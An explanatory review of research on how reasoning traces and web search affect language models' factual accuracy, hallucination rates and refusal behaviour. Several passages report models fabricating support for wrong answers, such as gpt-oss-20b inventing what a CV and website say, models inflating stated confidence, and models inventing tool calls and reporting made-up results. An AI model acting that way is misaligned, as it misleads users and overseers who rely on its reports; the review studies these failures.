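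One question was who the tenth king of Nepal was. With reasoning off, the model answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the prompt supplied the facts about the earlier kings. When the prompt contained filler instead of those facts, it named the seventh king.

The filter let through facts that mentioned the answer in another context, which might have given the model a hint. Gekhman and colleagues therefore tried a stricter filter that removed every fact containing the answer. The gain shrank, but the remaining facts still did considerably better than filler.

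### False facts in the trace

The model writes these related facts from memory, so some of them are wrong. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash use web search to check each fact in 100 traces per question. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the traces with only correct facts ended in a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

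Question difficulty could explain this gap. If a model knows little about an obscure person, it will probably get both the background and the answer wrong. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared traces with and without a false fact for the same question, using only questions with at least ten of each. They plotted the success rate of traces with a false fact against that of traces without one and fitted a line. If false facts made no difference, the slope would be 1. It was 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions.

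If such a line passes close to zero, a question that error-free traces get right 50% of the time would be answered correctly about 42% of the time when the trace contains a false fact. This drop is much smaller than the raw gap, so question difficulty probably explains a good part of the gap. Chance variation in the success rates also flattens a fitted line, so the true effect could be even smaller.

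Choosing only traces whose facts were all correct would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This isn't much use for answering questions, because checking each fact takes a web search, and someone with a search engine could look up the answer. It may be more useful in training, where developers could reward traces that state correct facts.

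### Facts that a model stores but doesn't recall

If reasoning improves recall, models must store facts that they fail to give when asked directly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such facts are by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of these facts is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

The researchers tested storage by showing a model the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears. With thinking off, the model had to continue the passage or answer a question about the missing detail. The fact counted as stored if the model succeeded in more than half of its attempts at either task. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions. Two went in the same direction as the text (where did Oasis play its first gig?), and two went the other way (which band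 played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). A fact counted as recalled only if the model got all four right more than half the time.

By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts without thinking, and 11% to 12% with thinking.

The definitions make the gap look wider than a looser test would, since a model needs to pass only one of two tasks for storage but all four for recall. The passage may also contain clues that help the model guess. But the definitions don't easily explain why rare facts were so much harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored but only 63.3% of the rare ones.

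Models were also worse at questions that reversed the direction of the text. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. The difference generally disappeared when the models chose from several options, so they could recognize answers they failed to produce.

Thinking helped most with the facts that were hardest to recall directly. In Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. In GPT-5, it added 19 points for reversed questions and 12 for the others. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they had failed to recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts that they didn't seem to store. This difference is good evidence that thinking mainly helps models retrieve what they know and only occasionally helps them work out an answer from other facts.

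Small models store far fewer facts than large ones, so they have fewer to recall through reasoning. The Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the one with 27 billion.

### Reasoning for longer

Zhao and colleagues tested how additional reasoning affects 14 models that already reason, and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They used a sample from the original SimpleQA, FACTS Parametric, which contains questions that people might type into a search engine, and FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. Some open models had no setting for reasoning effort, so the researchers added "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop reasoning.

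For most models, accuracy didn't rise consistently as reasoning got longer. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three sets. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than 2 points when its reasoning became nearly three times as long. GPT-5 gained a few points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, and nothing more at high effort.

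The main exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, which gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. The smallest budgets had often cut off their reasoning. One FRAMES question is who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana turned ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated a birth year of 1958 but then wrongly answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it also calculated that she would have turned ten in 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson.

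Longer reasoning often increased the number of wrong answers. When reasoning effort went from low to high on SimpleQA, the hallucination ratio rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. It fell for two of the 14 models, by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output.

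Most of these changes came from the models declining to answer more or less often. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had declined at low effort. By contrast, 93.1% of the wrong answers that Grok-3 mini avoided by thinking longer became refusals, and only 6.9% became right answers.

A model can reason its way to a wrong answer by inventing evidence for it. In one example, the question was when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an association for AI research. The correct answer is 1993. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b considered a few years and then wrote that it didn't know. At high effort, it suggested 2005, made up what his CV and the association's website might say, and treated these inventions as confirmation. It ended up "fairly sure" of 2005.

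Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. As further evidence, they report that wrong answers first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. But the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so their wrong answers probably appeared after more tokens. The example is better evidence for the bias than these percentages are.

Using the extra computation for separate attempts at the question was safer than using it for one long trace. Zhao and colleagues took a majority vote over up to 15 samples from each of five models. Accuracy still changed little for most models, but the hallucination ratio fell for all five, mainly because the majority answer was more often "I don't know".

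### What the weights can contain

Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why more reasoning can't keep improving recall. Let c be the question, A the correct answer, p the trained model, T all the text the model generates and R its final answer. The mutual information I(X; Y | c) measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X, given the question. Then

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; p | c)

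The model generates its reasoning from its weights and the question, so the reasoning can't contain more information about the correct answer than they do. The final answer depends only on the question and the reasoning, so it can't contain more either.

A result called Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on accuracy. If there are m equally likely answers, then

P(R ≠ A | c) ≥ 1 − (I(A; p | c) + log 2) / log m

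A birthday, for example, has 366 possible values. In bits, log 366 is about 8.5 and log 2 is 1. If the weights contain no information about the date, accuracy can't exceed 1/8.5, or about 12%. This limit is loose, since a blind guess would be right only 0.3% of the time. With 4 bits of information, the limit rises to 59%. With the full 8.5 bits, it is above 100% and so has no effect.

The same result explains how attempting more questions can produce more hallucinations. The share of all questions answered wrongly is at least the share attempted minus the limit on accuracy. If the limit is 12% and a model attempts 30% of such questions, it must answer at least 18% of all the questions wrongly. If longer reasoning leads it to attempt 80%, that minimum rises to 68%.

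A model's weights limit which facts it can recall, but a direct answer may express much less than the weights contain. The limit is the same whether the model answers at once or after 10,000 tokens, so it doesn't show whether reasoning will improve on a direct answer. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that direct answers often fall well short of this limit. Zhao and colleagues accept this point, and distinguish questions on which the model lacks information from those on which it fails to use what it has.

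The calculation also treats facts as arbitrary, with equally likely answers that are unrelated to one another. Many real facts are easier to guess. For example, a model that knows where a band comes from can rule out most of the clubs where the band might have played its first gig.

A search tool raises the limit by adding information from outside the model's weights to the text. When GPT-5 mini could search, more reasoning raised its accuracy on 200 hard questions designed for web research from 41.2% to 53.0% and lowered its hallucination ratio from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the hallucination ratio by more than 10 percentage points.

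### Why the two sets of results agree

Gekhman and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning. Zhao and colleagues mainly compared some reasoning with more, but they also tested six models with and without reasoning, and most were more accurate with it. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the share of attempted answers that were right.

| Model on SimpleQA, reasoning off → on | Accuracy | Hallucination ratio | Right when it answered |
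|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 45% → 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 15% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 38% → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 5% → 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 8% → 9% |

GPT-5's accuracy doubled at its low effort setting, which used an average of only 477 reasoning tokens. Raising the effort further brought little or no improvement. A short trace therefore seems enough for a model to recall most of what it will recall, which fits the finding that filler stopped helping after about 2,000 tokens.

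The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show why both accuracy and the hallucination ratio are necessary. With reasoning on, the model attempted 71% of the questions instead of 42%, and a similar share of its answers were correct. The extra questions were presumably harder, so it probably did recall more facts. But it also gave 19 more wrong answers per 100 questions, so someone who needed to avoid errors would have done better without reasoning. The two Qwen models recalled no more facts with reasoning on, but they made fewer errors because they declined to answer more often.

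Claude Sonnet 4's figures are less certain because, with reasoning on, its prompt also included an instruction to use its whole budget of thinking tokens.

More recent results suggest that high effort still adds little to recall. In September 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 44 on AA-Omniscience at high effort and 43 at the next level up. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 66% of the questions correctly one level below maximum effort and 67% at maximum.

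### Right answers that reasoning overturns

Reasoning can raise average accuracy and still make the answers to many questions worse. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2026) compares answers with and without thinking for each question in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. For Qwen3-8B, thinking turned a wrong answer into a right one on 11.74% of all questions and a right answer into a wrong one on 7.50%. The table, calculated from the paper's results for five sizes of Qwen3, gives the share of wrong direct answers that thinking corrected and the share of right direct answers that it made wrong.

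| Parameters | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 16% | 22% | +6.9 points |
| 4 billion | 20% | 15% | +6.3 points |
| 8 billion | 25% | 14% | +4.2 points |
| 14 billion | 26% | 11% | +3.7 points |
| 32 billion | 26% | 10% | +4.0 points |

With written reasoning, the smallest model was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than to correct a wrong one. Its accuracy still rose, because three quarters of its direct answers were wrong. Larger models changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, but even the largest did so for one in ten. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since two runs in the same mode would also differ on some questions.

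In one case, the model correctly answered directly that Australia administers Christmas Island. When it reasoned first, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. When reasoning changed a right answer to a wrong one, the trace often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure".

Wang and colleagues found it hard to predict which questions a model should answer directly and which it should think about first. They trained a small classifier to make this choice from the question alone. Averaged over six sets of questions, the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models were about 1 point less accurate with the classifier than when they thought every time.

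Training the model itself worked better. For each question, the model made six attempts with thinking and two without, and the training method rewarded each attempt according to how it compared with the average of all eight. Attempts with thinking therefore received smaller rewards when the direct answers did better. This raised average accuracy with thinking on from 22.8% to 25.5% for the smaller model and from 27.6% to 29.6% for the larger one.

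### Errors that are harder to detect

Written reasoning can also make the remaining errors harder to catch. Developers flag answers that may be wrong using signals such as the probability the model gave to its answer, its stated confidence and whether it gives the same answer when asked again. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested how well such signals work on four open models, with and without chain-of-thought prompting.

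Each signal's score is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious on that signal than a randomly chosen right one. A useless signal scores 50% and a perfect one 100%. On a set of science questions, chain-of-thought raised the accuracy of a small reasoning model from 67.4% to 87.9%, but the answer's probability became a worse guide to errors, and its score fell from 78% to 70%. With chain-of-thought, the model gave high probability to wrong answers as well as right ones.

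Across 768 combinations of model, prompt, dataset and detection method, the score fell in 440, or 57%. If chain-of-thought made no difference, we would expect about half to fall, so the effect is fairly modest. Some of the effect may come from the higher accuracy, because if reasoning corrects the easy errors, the ones that remain will be harder to spot.

Stated confidence can be especially misleading. Asked for Walter Matthau's first film, one model gave a wrong answer with a stated certainty of 0.2. With a step-by-step prompt, it wrote that it was relying on "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia". The answer was still wrong, but the stated certainty rose to 1.0. Repeated sampling was a better guide here because the answers varied, which showed that the model was less certain than it had stated. The right answer, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 samples in one test and 1 of 20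 in another. Methods that compare several answers generally remained more reliable in the study, though they require more computation.

### How often current models guess

Current models recall many more facts than those of a year ago, but several of the best still guess often. When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The highest score rose from 13 at that time to 44 by September 2026.

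Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy that September, 67%, and a score of 43. These figures imply about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions, and therefore a guessing rate of roughly 73%. So even a model that knows a lot may usually guess when it doesn't know the answer.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy to Claude Fable 5.2 and reports a guessing rate of 59% for Astra at maximum effort. The firm's October article on Google's Gemini 4 reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

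In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. This should have had little effect on guessing rates, which exclude the questions a model answers correctly.

MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that doesn't reason, had the lowest guessing rate in September, at 1%. But Gemini 4, a capable model, also declined most of the questions it couldn't answer, even when it put a lot of effort into reasoning. Reasoning therefore doesn't have to make a model guess more, and how much a model guesses seems to depend heavily on how developers train it.

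## How the ReAct loop works and which errors it removes

A search tool can supply facts missing from a model's weights, which written reasoning can't do. The ReAct prompt was an early way to make a model use such a tool without special training. In 2022 it nearly eliminated invented facts from one model's reasoning, but other errors replaced them and the model's accuracy on HotpotQA did not improve. Developers now train models to search, and search makes these models far more accurate on factual questions.

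### Thoughts as actions

Yao and colleagues describe a model with tools as choosing one action after another. At step t, the context cₜ is the question and everything added to it so far. A model that only acts picks its next action aₜ from a fixed set A, such as all possible searches, with probability π(aₜ | cₜ). ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L contains every possible piece of text. Any text the model chooses from L is called a thought.

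Tool calls and thoughts change the context in different ways:

- after a tool call aₜ, the new context is cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁), where oₜ₊₁ is the tool's result
- after a thought âₜ, the new context is cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

A thought returns no result, so it can only help by changing what the model does next. Choosing a good search may take several inferences from earlier results, and a thought lets the model write them down before searching.

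For factual questions, the whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
context = exemplars + question
repeat up to 7 times:
    the model writes a thought and an action
    if the action is finish[answer]: return the answer
    result = run the search or lookup
    context = context + thought + action + result
return no answer
```

The limit was seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER, because further steps didn't improve the scores.

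One of the exemplars that Yao and colleagues wrote by hand uses all three actions. The question concerns the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, and asks for the elevation range of the area that its eastern sector extends into. In shortened form, the solution runs:

| Step | Thought | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the area first, then its elevation | Search: Colorado orogeny | The opening of the page, which doesn't mention an eastern sector |
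| 2 | Look for that phrase on the page | Lookup: eastern sector | It extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | Find the elevation of the High Plains | Search: High Plains | The name refers to two different regions |
| 4 | Try the one in the United States | Search: High Plains (United States) | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
| 5 | This answers the question | Finish: 1,800 to 7,000 ft | |

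The thoughts at steps 2 and 4 respond to results that lacked the necessary information. The chain-of-thought exemplar for the same question simply states that the eastern sector extends into the High Plains, so a model that imitates it has to recall such facts.

### The 2022 scores

Yao and colleagues tested the prompts on PaLM 540B, with six exemplars for HotpotQA and three for FEVER. They also sampled 21 chain-of-thought answers to each question and took the most common one, a method called self-consistency.

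| Prompt | HotpotQA, exact match | FEVER, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (the static prompt) | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Chain-of-thought | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Chain-of-thought, majority of 21 | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Actions without thoughts | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct first, then majority vote | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote first, then ReAct | 34.2% | 64.6% |

On HotpotQA, ReAct scored slightly lower than both prompts without tools, but the gaps are too small to mean much. Yao and colleagues note that another paper measured 27.1% for standard prompting and 28.9% for chain-of-thought, so two measurements of the same method could differ by more than a point.

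ReAct had a clearer lead on FEVER, where it beat chain-of-thought by 4.6 points. A false claim on FEVER may differ from the truth in only one detail. One exemplar uses the claim that *Stranger Things* is set in Bloomington, Indiana, when it is set in Hawkins, Indiana. A model relying on memory could easily miss this error, but the first lines of the Wikipedia page show that the claim is false. The prompt with actions and no thoughts also beat chain-of-thought on FEVER, so more of the gain came from searching than from thinking between searches. Adding thoughts to actions raised the score by about 2 points on each test.

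Yao and colleagues deliberately gave the model a weak search tool so that it would have to work out what to look for. Systems trained specifically for these tests scored 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on FEVER, far higher than the model scored with any of the prompts.

Combining ReAct with the majority vote gave the two best scores. One combination starts with ReAct and uses the majority vote if ReAct gives no answer within the step limit, which scored 35.1% on HotpotQA. The other starts with the vote and switches to ReAct if the most common answer makes up less than half of the samples (10 or fewer of 21). Such disagreement suggests that the model probably can't answer reliably from memory, so a search is worthwhile. This combination scored 64.6% on FEVER. With only three to five samples per question, the combinations matched the vote alone with 21.

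The score of 35.1% can also be used to estimate how often ReAct ran out of steps. The fallback vote raised accuracy by 7.7 points, and it could change the result only on questions that ReAct had left unanswered. If the vote was right on a third of those questions, as it was on the whole test, ReAct must have run out of steps on about 23% of HotpotQA questions.

### Errors that disappeared and errors that replaced them

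To see why similar scores came from such different methods, Yao and colleagues sampled 50 right and 50 wrong HotpotQA answers from each of ReAct and chain-of-thought, and labeled them by hand. With chain-of-thought, 14% of the right answers and 56% of the wrong ones involved hallucinated reasoning or facts. With ReAct, the figures were 6% and 0%. Weighting these by each method's accuracy gives the share of all answers affected:

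- chain-of-thought: 0.294 × 14% + 0.706 × 56% ≈ 44%
- ReAct: 0.274 × 6% + 0.726 × 0% ≈ 2%

The same calculation for the other labels shows what happened to the rest:

| Share of all HotpotQA answers | Chain-of-thought | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with sound reasoning and facts | 25% | 26% |
| Right, despite hallucinated reasoning or facts | 4% | 2% |
| Right in substance, but phrased differently from the reference answer | 20% | 21% |
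| Wrong because of hallucinated reasoning or facts | 40% | 0% |
| Wrong because of other faulty reasoning, including loops | 11% | 34% |
| Wrong because the search found nothing useful | – | 17% |

ReAct removed errors that had affected 40% of chain-of-thought answers, but faulty reasoning rose by 23 percentage points and failed searches added another 17. When answers that exact match rejected only for their phrasing are counted as correct, ReAct and chain-of-thought were each right about 49% of the time.

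In much of the faulty reasoning, the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues suspected that this happened because the model always chose the most probable next token. They also suggest that the fixed pattern of thought, action and result left the model less free to plan its reasoning. A useless search result could disrupt that reasoning, and the model often failed to find a better query.

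*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu et al., 2025) separates errors due to missing or misused knowledge, which retrieval can reduce, from errors of inference, which call for better reasoning. With ReAct, PaLM made far fewer knowledge errors but more errors of inference.

The errors ReAct introduces may still be less harmful to a user than the ones it removes. When ReAct runs out of steps, it returns no answer, so the user can see that it failed, whereas a chain-of-thought answer with an invented fact looks like any other answer. HotpotQA scores don't reflect this advantage because a missing answer counts the same as a wrong one.

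The samples were small, so the true figure for chain-of-thought could be anywhere from about 34% to 54%, and ReAct's true hallucination rate could be several percent even though none appeared among its 50 wrong answers. Still, the gap between the two methods is far too wide to be due to chance. The labels are a greater concern, because ReAct's inventors assigned them and gave each wrong answer only one. A ReAct run with both a false statement and a loop might have been counted only as a reasoning error.

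### Whether the thoughts matter

Yao and colleagues also tested ReAct on tasks in which the model had to act rather than recall facts, and there thoughts made a much larger difference than on factual questions. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house, a player might have to find a pan, clean it and put it on a table. ReAct completed 71% of the games with the best of six sets of prompt examples and 57% on average, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. In WebShop, a simulated online store, ReAct bought a suitable product 40% of the time, compared with 30% for the prompt without thoughts.

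Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested what caused the gain in ALFWorld by changing the two exemplars in each prompt. In one version, they put all the thoughts before the first action. In another, they replaced the thoughts with placebo text with no information about the task. They also took one or both exemplars from a different type of task. The table shows how many games each model completed.

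| Model | ReAct | Thoughts at the start | Placebo thoughts | One dissimilar exemplar | Two dissimilar exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 46.6% | 30% | 28.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7% | 61.9% | 41% | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 43.3% | 36.6% | 16.6% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 50% | 30% | 60% | 6.6% |

All three GPT models did better with the thoughts at the start, and none did clearly worse with placebo thoughts. Verma and colleagues conclude that neither the placement nor the content of the thoughts explains ReAct's success, and that the models mostly copy from exemplars that resemble the task.

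Claude 3 Opus doesn't fit the first part of that conclusion. Its success rate was the highest of the four models with the ordinary ReAct prompt, but fell by almost half with placebo thoughts. GPT-4 and Opus each played only 60 games per prompt, so a difference of a few games could be luck. GPT-4's gain of 12 games from moving the thoughts and Opus's loss of 16 from the placebo are hard to explain by luck, but GPT-4's gain of 8 with the placebo could well be luck. The results show only that some models gain nothing from the content of ReAct's thoughts.

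With two dissimilar exemplars, every model failed almost all its games. Even a small difference between the exemplars and the task lowered GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate, which fell from 52% to 9% when it had to put away two objects and the exemplars showed only one. Some of the other failures may have come from missing information rather than a failure to reason. For tasks that involved heating an object, both exemplars showed how to put an object somewhere, which doesn't require a heating command.

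In ALFWorld, a player can plan to find a pan, clean it and put it away before seeing the house. But in a two-step factual question, the second search often depends on a name that appears only in the first result, so thoughts written at the start can't include it unless the model already knows it. Verma and colleagues tested only ALFWorld, so their results don't show whether thoughts between searches help with factual questions.

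### Training models to search

Yao and colleagues had already found that training worked better than putting examples in the prompt. With prompts alone, ReAct was the worst of four methods for the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, apparently because these models couldn't learn both reasoning and acting from a few examples. After the models were trained on 3,000 successful ReAct runs, ReAct was the best of the four. The trained 62-billion-parameter model also did better than the 540-billion-parameter model did with any of the prompts.

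Training the same models on answers alone (the standard format) or on chain-of-thought answers worked much less well. Yao and colleagues suggest that such training teaches a model to memorize particular facts, some of them false, while training on searches teaches it a skill it can apply to new questions.

Developers now routinely build this skill into their models. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to browse effectively for recent information, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In the search test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), each model receives a description of the same search engine and decides when to call it. A program runs the search and adds the results to the model's context. This is still the ReAct loop, but the model no longer needs worked examples to follow it. The top model, Gemini 3 Pro, made fewer searches on average than other leading models, so searching more often doesn't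 necessarily produce better answers.

*Search From the Start* (2026) moves this training into the earliest stage, when a model learns to predict text. A 400-million-parameter model trained this way scored 21.8% with search on FreshQA, which includes many questions whose answers change over time. Without search it scored 6.0%, about the same as an ordinary model of its size. Most of the gain came from facts that never change or change slowly. On fast-changing facts it scored 9.1%, compared with 6.1% for the ordinary model, a difference within the margin of error.

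### The same model with and without search

Search can greatly reduce errors in long answers. OpenAI asked its models for biographies of notable people, then had o3 check each claim with a web browser. When the models answered without browsing, OpenAI found errors in 24.2% of o3's claims and 3.7% of those from the reasoning version of GPT-5. With browsing, the rates fell to 5.7% and 1.0%. The benefit was smaller for questions about general concepts, where GPT-5's error rate fell from 1.1% to 0.7%, perhaps because its training had already covered most of the material.

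Exact details, such as citations, are harder for a model to produce from memory. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do*, which reprints part of a *Nature* article, reports that GPT-5 got 39% of citations wrong in a test without internet access.

Short questions show how search changes individual answers. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, whose current version uses tests from August 2026, gave four models 783 questions about facts that predated their training cutoffs. All four were more accurate when they could search. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 41.4% to 74.7%. It searched on 681 of the questions, with these results:

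| Answer without search | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 210 | 33 |
| Wrong | 295 | 143 |

Search corrected 67% of the wrong answers and overturned 14% of the right ones. In the trivia test by Wang and colleagues, thinking corrected only 16% to 26% of the wrong answers. The models and questions were different, but one would expect this contrast if the models lacked the facts to answer many of the questions. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that adding web search results also generally improved performance more than turning on reasoning did when the task was to find and correct false statements in a text.

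Search is most obviously needed for events after a model's training. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions from news articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025. One question was which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on the 18th. Search raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 37% to 83% and Grok 4 Fast's from 24% to 83%. The scores without search are well above zero partly because a model can often eliminate unlikely options. When GPT-5 mini did answer without searching, it was right 72% of the time.

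A model can answer more questions correctly when a program searches for every question than when the model chooses whether to search. Kale wrote 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' training, such as who currently holds an office. With built-in search, GPT-5 answered 71.4% correctly and Haiku 60.8%. Kale then turned off the built-in tool and used a program that ran a Google search for every question, had the same model summarize the top two results, and gave the model that summary. GPT-5 then answered 90.9% correctly and Haiku 85.3%.

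Haiku had failed to search on 9% of these questions, and it got all of those wrong. Those errors can explain at most 9 of the 24.5 points it gained, so the rest must come from differences in the queries, the search engines or the way the results reached the model. A fixed search step may therefore be better when someone knows that every question needs current information. But one search could answer each of these questions. If the second search depends on the first result, as in the Colorado example, the program needs some kind of loop.

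### Searching too little and too much

A model that can search does not always do so when it should. In the test by Pathirage and Srijomkwan, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and on only 2 of 200 general knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched on 39 of 191 news questions and answered 38 of those correctly. On 90 others, it declined to answer and did not search. Its accuracy rose only from 39% without the tool to 42% with it.

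Mistral's behavior may be partly due to the prompt, which instructed the models to search only for current information or obscure facts they didn't know. GPT-5 mini never received this instruction because of a software error. Grok received it and still searched on nearly all the news questions, so the instruction can't be the only cause.

Models also rely on clues in the question. Some of the news questions contained a time clue, such as a year or the word "recent". Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each model as the share of questions on which it searched and answered correctly, minus the share on which it should have searched but didn't. GPT-5 mini and Grok scored about 0.84 with a time clue and 0.57 to 0.58 without one. Including a date in the question is therefore an easy way to make a search more likely.

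Searching can also make a model answer when it should decline. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no answer. Some of the unanswerable questions, such as how many eggs tigers lay, rested on a false assumption, while others asked about the future or left out necessary information. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined fell from a little over half to 47.7%.

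Much of that fall came from one small model, Hermes 3 with 3 billion parameters, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell from 52.7% to 50.2%. Search thus hurt most of the models slightly on unanswerable questions and helped much more on answerable ones.

The harm depends on what the search finds. Few people write pages explaining that a question has no answer, so most results seem to offer one. Across six models, Xie and colleagues found that at least 89% of responses correctly declined to answer when all the retrieved documents indicated that the question was unanswerable, but at most 20% did when all the documents seemed to support an answer.

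Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high didn't help much. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose by only half a point and its rate of correct refusals fell by about one point, while the computation per correct response nearly tripled. When the researchers varied the number of searches it could make, accuracy improved most with the first search and stopped rising after about seven.

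Changing the prompt was more effective. Xie and colleagues told six models that they could decline unanswerable questions. Correct refusals rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. Examples of suitable refusals raised correct refusals further, to 63.4%, with accuracy at 69.6%. In applications where users often ask flawed questions, the gain in correct refusals is probably worth the small loss of accuracy.

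Needless calls can cause errors with other tools as well. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools Always Beneficial?*, describe a model that could zoom in on parts of a picture. Asked where a person was in relation to a car, it zoomed in on the car alone, lost sight of the person and answered wrongly. To discourage such calls, they trained another model, penalizing it whenever it used the zoom tool and then answered wrongly.

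### Bad queries and bad sources

Even when a model is right to search, it may search for the wrong thing. Kale had two annotators examine samples of wrong answers that followed a search. On facts that predated Haiku's training cutoff, 58% of these errors by Haiku came from a poor query, such as one that left out an important name or date. Another 28% came from outdated or inadequate sources, and only 15% from misreading a source that contained the answer. On facts that had changed recently, poor sources were the most common cause, at 48%, since many web pages still give the old answer.

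These proportions suggest that checking the query and the dates of the sources will catch more errors than checking whether the model read its sources correctly. Failed searches were already one of the main causes of ReAct's wrong answers in 2022.

Searching again often didn't correct a bad start. On the older facts, Haiku was right 78% of the time after one search and 35% after two. A second search is therefore a warning sign that the answer may be wrong, though it didn't necessarily cause the errors, because models are more likely to search again when a question is hard.

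A model's stated confidence, by contrast, becomes less useful as a warning when the model can search. Kale measured the average gap between how confident the models were and how often they were right. For Haiku, it grew from 0.14 without search to 0.26 with it, and the other three models also became more overconfident. Access to search seems to have raised the models' confidence even when it hadn't led to the right answer.

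### Invented tool calls

A model may also invent a tool or a tool's result. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 296 requests that require a specific tool, such as giving the current time in Park Forest Village. In one version the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response was to say that it lacked the necessary tool, but some models made up a clock function and reported the time it had supposedly returned.

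When Qwen3-8B had an irrelevant tool, turning on thinking raised its rate of invented or misused tools from 36.2% to 56.8%. When it had no tools, the rate was 4.1% without thinking and 5.4% with it, a difference of about four responses.

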